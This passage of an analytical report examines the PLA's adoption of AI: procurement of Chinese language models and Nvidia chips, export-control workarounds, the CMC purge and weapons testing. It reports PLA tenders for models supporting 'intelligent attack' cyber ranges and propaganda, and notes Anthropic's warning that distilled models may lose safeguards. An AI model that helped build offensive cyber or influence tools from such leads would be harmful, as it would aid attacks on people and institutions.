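Li noted that frontline networks built from many kinds of commercial equipment are hard to destroy but hard to join into one system, because their standards differ. The PLA's shared cloud has the opposite problem, because the common standards that let units exchange data also make it easier for one software fault or intrusion to affect everyone. The base building the cloud plans to spread the hardware across many sites and run it as a single system. That should limit the damage from a missile, but it would do less against corrupted data. Li's examples are all foreign, so his article shows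 what worries PLA officers but not how well their own network would survive.

A network of this kind also needs a lot of construction. *聚焦“新基建”夯实作战支撑* (2026), a *PLA Daily* article of 15 September, called for new military information, integrated and innovation infrastructure. In Chinese civilian policy, these terms cover, respectively, networks and data centers, older facilities such as power grids with digital equipment added, and research facilities. The article argued that combat power increasingly depends on infrastructure as war becomes intelligentized. It is a proposal and does not show that anyone has approved or paid for a data center.

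## Where do the AI models and chips come from, and what does the PLA use them for?

As far as public records show, the PLA gets its language models from DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Zhipu and other Chinese companies that also supply offices and app developers. PLA units have asked for models to sort intelligence, support commanders, train cyber units and coordinate drones. They have also kept asking for chips from the American company Nvidia, although the United States has restricted sales of the best ones to China since October 2022.

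A language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to write, answer questions and reason. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone can download such a model, adapt it and run it on a computer with no internet connection. A military can therefore use it on a closed network without the developer's help or knowledge.

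Most of the evidence consists of procurement notices, patents and research papers that American analysts and journalists have collected. These are more specific than the essays in the *PLA Daily*, but they record purchases and research and contain little about how units use the software.

### What a tender or a patent can show

When a PLA unit wants to buy software openly, it publishes a request for proposals, or tender, listing the functions it wants. Companies bid, and the unit publishes an award notice naming the winner. The supplier then has to deliver the system, the unit has to test it, and officers have to start using it, usually out of public view. A tender is good evidence that the unit wants the software. An award notice is stronger evidence, because it shows that the PLA chose a supplier and often what it agreed to pay, but the software may still arrive late, work badly or sit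 unused.

Patents and papers are evidence of research. An inventor can apply for a patent on something nobody has built, and papers often report results from a laboratory or simulation. The public record also omits classified purchases, so it is incomplete even as a list of what the PLA wants.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of PLA requests from January 2023 to December 2024 for AI to help with command, intelligence and targeting. Most had fairly small budgets, and deadlines were often only three to six months away, which CSET interprets as a sign of experiments and prototypes. This is convincing, since equipping a whole service would take more money and time. Many requests were for ways to find American ships and submarines. Others were for decision aids, which the PLA sees as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps.

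### What PLA units want language models to do

All of those requests predate R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. PLA buyers took it up quickly. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a Jamestown Foundation study by Cheung and Lau (2025), found dozens of procurement documents naming DeepSeek within about six months. Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records for an investigation that the Taipei Times (2025) carried in October. BusinessWorld's version says Reuters counted a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen.

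Later studies found a wider range of models in PLA procurement. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* found tenders for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech-software company iFlytek in three years of PLA notices. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint investigation of Chinese models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) and *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) describe the investigation's military purchasing records, where Zhipu's GLM, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax also appear.

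| Purpose | What the PLA asked for | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | A DeepSeek system to translate, extract key information, compare images and analyze flight paths (August 2025) | McFaul and Bresnick |
| Command | Servers for a command system, able to run DeepSeek and Qwen (January 2026) | IANS |
| Unmanned systems | Command and control of a group of unmanned vehicles, using DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
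| Cyber training | A practice range on which DeepSeek would support "intelligent attack" | IANS |
| Influence | A DeepSeek model for "psychological attack" and propaganda systems | McFaul and Bresnick |
| Simulation | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for electromagnetic and infrared modeling with DeepSeek and Qwen (May 2025) | McFaul and Bresnick |
| Office work | GLM models for a military office network (October 2024) | IANS |

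Banks and hospitals might also use a language model for much of this work. The records in the House report include medical notes and advice to doctors. In PLA theorists' terms, such purchases add AI to existing tasks without changing the force's structure.

The request for a system to control unmanned vehicles is closest to Xi's July sentence because it combines drones with AI, but it is only a request. In February 2025 the arms manufacturer Norinco unveiled a product, the P60, a vehicle that runs on DeepSeek and, according to Reuters, can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometers an hour. A language model would be an odd choice for steering at that speed, so DeepSeek may interpret orders or plan tasks while other software drives.

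The cyber range shows how hard such projects are to count. The House committees cited a notice of 10 July that required DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick found the same two phrases in a notice that a unit in Anhui Province published in March 2025. The PLA may be building two ranges, or one unit may have advertised the same project again after the first attempt failed. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, so the headline of the ChinaTechNews summary, that the military "uses" AI for cyber drills, overstates what the records show.

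Intelligence analysis is the use for which there is some evidence that the PLA has received a model. *Artificial Eyes* (2025), a study by the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, draws on PLA articles, papers, patent applications, procurement records and contractors' publicity. A Chinese defense contractor said that it had supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for open-source intelligence, the analysis of news, social media and other public material. Recorded Future concluded that the PLA was "likely" using DeepSeek for such work. Contractors have a reason to boast about military customers, so this evidence probably doesn't support a stronger conclusion. Recorded Future also thinks the PLA probably worries that foreign agencies will use the same technology to plant convincing false material for PLA analysts to collect.

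The PLA has not settled how useful these models are. According to the Jamestown Foundation, some powerful institutions back deploying DeepSeek, while others remain skeptical.

### Training on American models, running on a drone

Chinese military researchers have also used American models, though mostly indirectly, through distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a stronger model's answers to many questions. The smaller model gains part of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Distillation is common throughout the industry, and the dispute is about doing it without permission from the stronger model's developer.

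Reuters published a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on 31 July, the day after Xi's talk, and AsiaOne reproduced it as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analyzed more than 60 of the papers. In one, researchers from PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code. They considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, so they used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run entirely inside military networks.

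Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for software that monitors social media. Both American models were long out of date by 2026. Papers take time to appear, so the review is a better guide to the method than to the models researchers use now.

Two other papers in the review apply the method to targeting. In 2024 researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology described shrinking an image-processing model to fit on a drone, where it could analyze live video and support navigation and targeting after the drone lost its radio link. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines.

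This is possible because running a small model takes far less computing than training a large one. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Running a model takes two for each weight and each token it processes. Suppose that a large model has 100 billion weights and learns from 10 trillion tokens, and that a small one has 1 billion weights and handles 100 tokens a second:

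- Training the large model: 6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion = 6 × 10²⁴ operations
- Running the small model for one second: 2 × 1 billion × 100 = 2 × 10¹¹ operations

The small model would have to run for almost a million years to use as much computing as the large one needed for training. A chip that performs ten trillion operations a second could run it with capacity to spare and would fit on a drone, though the drone would still have to power and cool it. The figures differ for image models, but the gap between training a large model and running a small one is just as clear. A shortage of data-center chips therefore does little to stop the PLA from putting AI on a drone. The shortage matters earlier, in training the large model from which the small one learns.

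### State arms companies, universities and private firms

Chinese leaders have tried for decades to connect the arms industry with the civilian economy. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged military factories to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and under Xi the policy has aimed to bring civilian companies, universities and technology into defense work. Officials now use the name less often in public, but the "integrated national strategic system" that Xi called for in July has the same aim. Xinhua's readout does not mention companies in its paragraph on that system.

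*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) has the best figures on who supplies the PLA. McFaul and her colleagues used keyword searches and language models to find 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and checked a sample by hand. "AI-related" here includes autonomous vehicles, virtual reality and logistics systems as well as language models. About 1,560 organizations won at least one contract, and the paper looks closely at the 338 that won two or more.

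| Supplier | Contracts | Share of contracts | Disclosed value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | about 410 | 26% | $242.9 million | 63% |
| Universities and research institutes | 423 | 26% | $43.4 million | 11% |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 764 | 48% | $100.8 million | 26% |

The figure of 410 is an estimate based on the total and average value of the state companies' awards and the share without a published price. The shares are calculated from the rows of the table.

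Private companies won almost half the contracts, but most of the money went to state companies. The average state contract was worth about $747,000, more than four times the private average. CETC, the defense company that assessed China's drone swarms, won 90 contracts, the most of any state company. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92, and the seven universities closest to the arms industry together won 114. iFlytek Digital won the most of any private company, with 20, including one for speech translation and one for a decision aid.

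McFaul and colleagues counted a company as private, or "non-state", if it did not report state ownership, but they expect many of these companies to have informal or hidden ties to the state. iFlytek Digital was a subsidiary of iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were among its ultimate owners afterward.

Demand grew over the two years. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 percent (the study reports 16, which does not match its own counts). The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled only $535.5 million over the two years, or roughly a thousandth of China's announced defense spending. Secret contracts would raise the total by an unknown amount.

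It is unclear whether military-civil fusion deserves the credit. Companies reporting no state ownership won 61 percent of the contracts for which they appear as bidders, and state companies won 63 percent. These similar rates are consistent with fair competition but don't prove it, because each notice lists only the three most competitive bids and a company that expects to lose may never bid. Tang is more skeptical. In 2019 the *PLA Daily* warned that civilian participation was slow or stalling in some regions, and in 2025 officials were still adjusting the certificates that companies need. The new five-year plan provides for better "green channels" (绿色通道), or fast lanes, for advanced civilian technology. Tang takes the need for these lanes as a hint that the ordinary route is still blocked.

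The PLA can avoid part of this problem by using open-weight models. A unit can download Qwen for free and pay a small local company to install it, so Alibaba does not have to become a defense contractor.

### What the companies say

That also makes the companies' responsibility hard to judge, because a developer could truthfully deny working with the PLA even if PLA units used its model. Few developers have commented, and the companies that Reuters approached in October 2025 did not reply.

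Zhipu is on the US government's Entity List of organizations that need a license to receive American technology. The House committees alleged that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit visited its Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the company and the unit, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The visits could have been for a sales meeting, technical support or part of a closer relationship.

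The Trump administration accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distillation. Moonshot denied this and credited its own innovations, but its denial did not cover who uses the model. China's government has accused Washington of AI "hegemonism" and said that American companies use similar methods. Anthropic told Reuters that it sells no commercial access to Claude in China and watches for violations, and warned that a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards. OpenAI did not respond.

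Nvidia says the PLA neither needs nor trusts its products. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. However, procurement records show that PLA buyers do want them.

### The chips that military buyers ask for

The largest study of those records is *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. It covers more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, over 540 of which name a particular model of AI chip. Nvidia's A100 appears in 177 records, and the A800, a slower version Nvidia made to comply with the first US limits, appears in 70. The more powerful H100 appears in 58, and its slower version, the H800, appears in 17.

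These are counts of records, not chips, and one record could be for a single server or a whole cluster. Some of the A100 records may predate the October 2022 ban, since the period begins before it. Not every buyer succeeded, as WireScreen reports failed tenders and shortages among suppliers. The study's title is therefore too strong for many of the records, but not all. The National University of Defense Technology, for example, awarded a contract worth 396 million yuan (about $55 million) for a cluster of 474 linked servers, the largest in the study.

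WireScreen found 374 companies in this trade, from listed distributors to companies with one employee. Some buyers asked for a server from an approved Chinese brand with Nvidia chips inside, so that the purchase looked domestic. Buyers can also rent computing by the hour from a company that keeps the chips in its own data center in China, so customs officers have no shipment to stop. McFaul and Bresnick report that in July 2024 a PLA unit requested 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to have Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.

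Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo replied that advanced AI systems usually need at least a hundred thousand chips, far more than the records show, according to Tom's Hardware. He is right about training the largest models. If each of the 474 servers held eight AI chips, a common number, the cluster would have fewer than 4,000. But running a finished model requires far fewer chips than training one. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Two H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold it, so the laboratory that asked for sixteen could have run several copies.

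### US export controls at the end of 2026

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but in December 2025 the Trump administration made it possible for Nvidia to get licenses to export the H200, an improved H100. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is one of the seven defense universities and is under US sanctions, has since bought H200 chips and rented computing power, according to *算力缺口「相當大」！* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet Newtalk. Newtalk also reported in November that Nvidia had announced an end to shipments of its licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200.

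Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips abroad. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule against this, effective immediately. Overseas data centers that serve companies from China and certain other countries must now identify their end users (Associated Press, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licenses because the department sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted there. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the new licenses (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

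The rule is too recent to have had a measurable effect. It applies to data centers outside China, so it does not directly cover a PLA unit that rents smuggled or older chips inside the country. Members of Congress want to go further, with bills to track chips after sale and let Congress review licenses for China.

### Are Chinese chips good enough?

Many PLA notices require domestic technology, so the PLA would evidently prefer to avoid American chips. The main alternatives are Huawei's Ascend and Cambricon's Siyuan. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) summarizes an annual report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The report found that both alternatives still trail Nvidia's best products. Newtalk's account attributes the gap to weaknesses in chip manufacturing, memory and production equipment, and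 to the lack of an equal to CUDA, the software used to program Nvidia chips.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) relays industry reports that the authorities pressed DeepSeek to train the successor to R1 on Huawei chips. The company reportedly had trouble with Huawei's software, unstable performance, and slow connections between chips. By April 2026 it was reportedly using Huawei and Cambricon chips for its V4 model. The reported problems mainly affect training, in which thousands of chips must work together for weeks, and matter much less to a headquarters that runs a finished model on one server.

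McFaul and Bresnick argue that chips nevertheless seriously limit the PLA, because China's best models come from commercial companies that need computing power to improve them, so slowing those companies also slows the PLA. Billman's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* (2026) cites research by Epoch AI that over 90 percent of 130 language models released in China from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western chips. It also cites an estimate that smugglers brought in around 140,000 American chips in 2024, which supplied up to 40 percent of the computing used to train AI models.

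The opposing argument is that China already has enough chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the American stock at 14.3 million AI chips and China's at 4.6 million, but argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one laboratory. It estimates that about 100,000 chips, some 2 percent of China's stock, would match a leading American training run. China's models are also close behind America's. According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview five months earlier because it was so good at hacking.

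The second view is more persuasive for most of the uses in the PLA's notices. Translation, summaries, office work and target recognition on a drone need models that already exist and hardware that Chinese companies can supply. American controls cannot recall weights that a unit has already downloaded. Chips limit the PLA more where it would need a lot of computing power at once, such as for large simulations or for running thousands of military agents, the AI systems that its theorists expect to carry out tasks on their own. Chips also affect how good next year's Chinese models will be, and a lead of a few months could matter in cyber warfare, where each side searches for flaws before the other can repair them.

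## Can the PLA carry it out during a purge?

The PLA can probably keep buying drones and software while Xi removes its senior officers. The purge is a bigger obstacle to building the intelligent military system, the last part of his instruction, because that requires commanders with enough authority to reorganize the force. When Xi spoke on 30 July 2026, the CMC had only two active members, himself and a general who had led the military's anti-corruption body until earlier that month. The party's October plenum added no members to the commission.

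Official notices are good evidence of who has lost a post, although they often come months late and rarely explain much. The evidence on the purge's effects is weaker, consisting of foreign assessments, arms companies' revenues and complaints in the PLA's own newspaper.

### The high command in July 2026 and after

The CMC had seven members after the 2022 party congress. Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026) gives the dates of members' removals through 24 January 2026, when state media announced investigations of two more generals.

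| Member | Position | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | Still in post |
| Zhang Youxia | First-ranked vice chairman | Under investigation from January 2026 |
| He Weidong | Vice chairman | Purged in October 2025 |
| Li Shangfu | Defense minister | Purged in October 2023 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Under investigation from January 2026 |
| Miao Hua | Head of the Political Work Department | Purged in November 2024 |
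| Zhang Shengmin | Discipline chief | Vice chairman since October 2025; replaced as discipline chief in July 2026 |

Zhang Youxia and Liu still held their titles on 30 July. China's party CMC and state CMC work as a single institution, and the legislature did not remove the two generals from the state CMC until 28 August, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026).

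Which posts were lost matters as much as how many. The Joint Staff Department plans operations involving several services, and the Political Work Department strongly influences promotions. Li Shangfu and Zhang Youxia had each headed the department that buys the PLA's weapons. Neither remaining member made his career in operations or weapons.

The Straits Times' *Xi replaces anti-corruption leader in purge of China's army* (2026) calls the campaign, which began in mid-2023, the country's biggest military purge in half a century. CSIS estimated in February that it had probably claimed more than 100 senior commanders since 2022, according to *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges* (Li, 2026) in the Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the party. In June six generals lost their seats in the legislature (Phoebe Zhang, 2026, *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid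 ongoing anti-corruption drive*). In August Ju Qiansheng also lost his seat. He had commanded the Strategic Support Force, which the PLA dissolved when it created the force that now runs its network.

When the Central Committee met from 26 to 29 October, 162 members attended. Before its October 2025 plenum it had 205 members, including 42 from the military high command, according to Brookings. This year's plenum confirmed the expulsion of 33 people from the party, according to its communiqué. The CMC had reported on the cases of 16 of them, including Zhang Youxia and Liu. The others include Lei Fanpei, a former head of the state shipbuilding group, and Yuan Jie, a former head of the missile maker CASIC, though the communiqué doesn't give their posts.

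The committee also promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, but the communiqué lists no new CMC members. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) describes him as the CMC's only member besides Xi. The next party congress will meet in the second half of 2027, and NPR's *China's military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026) predicts a new commission that autumn. The PLA could therefore reach its centenary on 1 August 2027 with two people on its top command body.

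Xi has been refilling posts lower down. On 3 July he promoted two officers to general. One of them, Zhang Shuguang, replaced Zhang Shengmin as head of the military's anti-corruption body. In August CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) found newly promoted generals in charge of key commands, while acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to hold many other senior posts. By November, according to The Star's *China's new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026), observers had used insignia and seating arrangements at a meeting in Beijing to identify new chiefs of the theatre commands, the regional headquarters that would direct joint operations in a war. A post that looks empty from abroad may be filled, so foreign counts of vacancies are rough.

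In the English text of Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), the party leadership claims to have removed "serious dangers" hidden in the military. But two weeks later, *China's Military Purges Accelerate* (Wright, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the purge was still under way, led by Zhang Shengmin.

### How a purge slows a technology program

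Vacancies do the most harm when a decision affects several services. Suppose the navy and the rocket force describe a target's position in different formats, and each would have to rewrite its software to adopt the other's. Neither can give orders to the other, so someone above both has to choose. The Information Support Force answers directly to the CMC for this reason, but units still held back their data. With two people on the commission, either Xi has to find time for such a dispute or it falls to staff officers who may lack the rank to settle it. An acting commander also has a reason to delay a decision, because the permanent commander may reverse it.

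Officers who keep their posts may become cautious. Analysts cited by the Associated Press think Xi's campaign against corruption now also covers officials who underperform. This is a problem for AI projects because developers learn from failed trials. An officer who spends money on a drone swarm that doesn't work may have to show investigators that he was neither bribed nor incompetent. It is safer to buy a familiar product and to ask a superior to approve every step. PLA theorists want commanders to delegate more decisions to small units and machines, but a commander who expects to be held personally responsible for any mistake will be reluctant to do so.

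The purge's effect is easiest to measure in contracts. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) ranks the world's hundred largest arms companies by military sales. In 2024 the combined arms revenues of the eight Chinese companies on the list fell by 10 percent, while revenues rose in every other region. Arms revenues fell by 31 percent at Norinco, which makes the automated strike system and the DeepSeek-equipped vehicle described earlier. *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2024* (Scarazzato, Tian and colleagues, 2025) attributes the Chinese decline to corruption allegations that led the authorities to postpone or cancel major contracts.

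Arab News' *China's military firms struggle as corruption purge bites, report says* reports that corruption cases forced changes at the top of Norinco and of CASC, a state company that makes rockets and satellites, after which the government reviewed their work and projects ran late. The aircraft maker AVIC also delivered military aircraft more slowly.

The purge seems to have interfered less with adding AI to existing tasks than with large weapons programs. McFaul and colleagues found that the number of public AI-related contracts the PLA awarded rose in 2024, the year Norinco's revenue fell sharply. Most of these contracts were small. A unit can buy a server and some software without a decision in Beijing, while a large order for missiles or armored vehicles needs many approvals from people who may be under investigation. The comparison is imperfect because the contract count excludes secret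 contracts, which the companies' revenues may include.

The freeze may also have eased. SIPRI's *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026), published on 7 December, reports that arms revenues rose in every region in 2025. Xinhua's *World's top arms makers post record revenues of 766 bln USD* (2026) covers the same data and gives totals for Japan and South Korea but none for China. Asian and Pacific companies earned $146 billion, up from the $130 billion that SIPRI had reported for 2024. Growth rates for the Japanese and South Korean companies imply that they added about $6 billion of that $16 billion increase, so a Chinese recovery could account for some of the rest. This is only a hint, because SIPRI's figures for the two years may use different prices and cover different companies.

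### How it could help

A military that buys through bribery gets bad equipment. A supplier might pay an officer to accept radios that work on a quiet test range but fail under jamming. Software makes such fraud easier because a company can build a demonstration around the few cases its program handles well. The PLA would end up with a network of parts that passed inspection but would fail in a war. Canceling such a contract lowers the supplier's revenue but improves the force, so some of the fall in revenue that SIPRI measured could be good for the PLA.

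In his July remarks, Xi linked honest procurement to the modernization program. According to Xinhua's Chinese readout, he called for fighting corruption and for a supervision system for major projects that would guarantee a minimum (托底) of quality, capability and honesty.

A purge might also weaken officers who block reform. The Strategist's *Xi's latest moves show corruption is still a big military problem* argues that the Political Work Department had gone largely unchecked and that its hold on promotions presumably worsened factionalism. On this view, Xi made Zhang Shengmin a vice chairman to replace that hierarchy with one built around supervision. If promotion depended less on patrons, officers might have less reason to guard their own unit's data and suppliers. But inspectors can punish bribery much more easily than they can make two services design a common database.

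These benefits depend on what happens after the arrests. Investigators can remove a corrupt buyer quickly, but his successor needs technical staff, honest test results and enough job security to reject a powerful company's product. No public evidence shows that the PLA has put these in place. The purge has also lasted more than three years, so buyers have waited a long time for stable rules.

### Hampered or hardly affected?

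Foreign assessments of the damage seem to disagree. Reuters reported in July that the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London had found in February that the purges had hampered readiness and left serious deficiencies in the PLA's command structure. Bloomberg's report on the July session, which The Star appears to have carried, said that daily operations and technological progress seemed less affected. It cited a test that month of a submarine-launched ballistic missile over the Pacific, and satellite images indicating that two shipyards had launched new types of submarine in 2026.

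Both can be right, because the IISS was judging the chain of command, while a missile test shows that one crew, one weapon and one set of procedures work. The PLA can carry out such a test with half its senior posts empty. Submarines take years to build, so one launched in 2026 reflects orders and designs from before much of the purge, as do the drones the PLA has shown since Xi's talk. If frozen contracts in 2024 delayed new designs, the effect might not be visible until 2027 or later.

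The IISS finding is the more relevant of the two to the intelligent military system. The PLA can meet the first part of Xi's sentence, on unmanned technology, by letting factories and individual units continue their current work. The network requires more agreement among the services. The system as a whole would require new command structures and new limits on who may decide what, which only the PLA's top leaders can authorize.

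James Char expected technology to get "substantial resources" but appointments to the Central Military Commission to come first. These expectations are compatible because the PLA can buy equipment immediately, but someone has to decide which headquarters to abolish when software takes over part of its work. Until Xi fills the commission, extra money will probably go to whatever is easiest to buy.

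The purge hasn't changed the policy. Brookings describes the October 2025 plenum as combining extensive purges with continuity. That plenum removed ten members of the Central Committee and adopted the recommendations that introduced the phrase "intelligent military system". The Strategist's *CCP's Fourth Plenum did little to ease China's internal military turmoil* (2025) recounts that the defense ministry had announced the expulsion of nine officers, including He Weidong and Miao Hua, a few days earlier. The leadership has pursued the purge and the program together from the start, so it evidently doesn't see either as a reason to delay the other.

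### The obstacles that PLA writers name

Filling the vacant seats on the CMC would not remove the problems that PLA writers complain about. In a *PLA Daily* commentary of 25 November, Zhang Xicheng wrote that newly equipped units keep their old habits because their commanders still think in terms of mechanized war. A commander might, for example, receive drones that can search a wide area by themselves but send them one at a time to places he has already chosen, as he would send a patrol. The unit would then fight as it did before, even though its new equipment worked perfectly.

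To make up for the shortage of trained people, Zhang wanted the PLA to develop officers who understand algorithms and are also good tacticians. Few people have both skills because they normally belong to different careers. Someone with both would see, for example, that a drone is likely to miss an enemy column hiding under trees if its software has learned only from pictures of vehicles in the open. A programmer may not know that the column will hide there, and an infantry officer may not know how the software was trained.

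This shortage undermines the PLA's hope that decision aids will make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. An officer who cannot judge a plan himself cannot tell when the software has produced a bad one. The aids would help most with routine tasks and least in unfamiliar situations, where a weak officer most needs help.

Zhang also urged speed. He compared intelligentization to a quiz question that goes to whoever answers first, and warned that a military half a beat behind would find it hard to catch up. Xi had asked for gradual construction four months earlier. The two positions are compatible if the leadership wants units to start now and finish later, but an officer who reads both could reasonably wonder whether he is more likely to get into trouble for being slow or for wasting money.

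Commentaries like this are meant to motivate readers, and Zhang names no unit and gives no numbers. Still, the military's own newspaper printed these criticisms nearly four months after Xi's talk. They match more detailed accounts of broken links and private data from the Information Support Force, so they probably describe common problems.

### Testing without a war

Directly after the sentence on AI, Xi asked the PLA to do "combat-realistic testing and evaluation" (实战化检验评估) well. He had just made fighting capability the standard for judging modernization, so the PLA needs a way to measure it. The purge gives him another reason to want such testing, since dishonest suppliers and buyers can sign false certificates.

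A thorough test of, say, target-recognition software for a drone would go through several steps:

1. Engineers run the software on images it did not see in training.
2. They fly it on a range, with real vehicles and real weather.
3. Ordinary soldiers use it against an opposing force that is free to jam, hide and set out decoys.
4. Evaluators who work for neither the unit nor the manufacturer compare the results with what the PLA asked for, and can reject the product.

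The third step makes a test realistic, because without an opponent who can act freely, the soldiers learn only whether the drone can find targets that stay where the planners put them.

Reliable results also take many trials. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers often want to be able to say that a system worse than their limit would have had no more than a 5 percent chance of passing:

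- After 30 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be nearly 10 percent, because 0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05.
- To show that the rate is below 1 percent takes 299 trials without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05.

By this standard, the GJ-11 drone's televised first-shot hit is very weak evidence of its accuracy, since a weapon that missed 95 times in 100 would still have a 5 percent chance of hitting on its first shot.

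Each added condition multiplies the number of trials needed. Testing by day and night, with and without jamming, and over land and sea means eight combinations, or 2,392 trials at 299 each. Good test design and simulation can reduce that total, but the PLA's theorists also want software that changes during a campaign. Strictly, each new version needs testing again, because a change that helps the drone see through smoke may make it perform worse at night.

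War forces this kind of test on an army. In Ukraine, a drone unit finds out within days that the enemy's jamming has changed. The PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. The purge removed Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. According to Li, they were among the few serving generals with battlefield experience, Zhang from the 1979 war and Liu from the border clashes of the 1980s.

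It is easy to exaggerate how much the absence of officers who fought in Vietnam matters. Their experience there did not teach them to manage drone swarms. The United States has a similar gap, having fought often since 1979 but not against a navy like China's. Still, officers who have seen plans fail and reports prove wrong in combat may be readier to believe an unfavorable test result.

Because the PLA is at peace, the opposing force in its exercises behaves as PLA officers think Americans or Taiwanese would. Software trained on the results learns to defeat that imagined enemy. If the real enemy acts differently, even hundreds of successful trials won't show whether the software would work in a war.

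Commanders want to win exercises that their superiors watch, so umpires may hesitate to fail them. The purge could make this worse if officers fear that investigators will treat a failed test as evidence of a crime. It could equally make evaluators bolder if the leadership protects those who report faults. The signal unit in the Karakoram mountains lost its exercise because of a broken link, which is a small sign that some PLA umpires do fail people. However, the *PLA Daily* told the story because the unit then fixed the problem.

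### Signs of progress and of stalling

| What to watch | Would suggest progress | Would suggest stalling |
|---|---|---|
| CMC after the 2027 congress | Seats for officers from operations, weapons or networks | Empty seats, or mostly discipline and political officers |
| Senior posts | Confirmed commanders who stay for several years | Acting commanders and repeated replacements |
| Procurement notices | Large contracts covering several services, with upkeep and training | The same small prototypes, advertised again |
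| Arms company revenues | A lasting recovery at Norinco and CASC | More postponed or canceled contracts |
| Reports of tests | Equipment that failed, went back for changes and then passed against a free opponent | Only successes, usually at the first attempt |
| Skilled people | New career paths for officers who know both algorithms and tactics | The same complaints in the *PLA Daily* year after year |

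None of these signs is conclusive. The PLA may stop publishing notices because a program has become important enough to hide, and a newspaper may stop printing complaints because its editor was told to. Several signs pointing the same way would be stronger evidence than any one alone.

The membership of the new CMC will probably be the earliest clear sign, and the party can hardly keep it secret. A new drone at a parade in 2027 would be much weaker evidence, because the PLA would probably have ordered it before Xi gave his instruction.

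## Who would decide to use force, people or machines?

The PLA has published no rule on when an officer must approve an attack that a machine proposes, and Xinhua's readout of Xi's July talk does not mention the issue. PLA writers mostly expect people to keep deciding whether to start a war or use nuclear weapons, while machines make more of the decisions to fire individual shots. China's diplomats say that weapons must always stay under human control, but China has accepted no binding limit written specifically for AI.

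The evidence on the PLA's thinking is essays by officers and academics, which do not show how the PLA has programmed any weapon. The evidence on China's commitments is mostly diplomatic statements. The main source for the most recent commitment is a television interview with an American official.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe a person's place in a decision by its relation to the "loop", the cycle of observing, judging, deciding and acting.

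- **In the loop:** a person must approve each attack. A drone finds a truck and sends its picture to an officer, and the drone cannot fire until the officer agrees.
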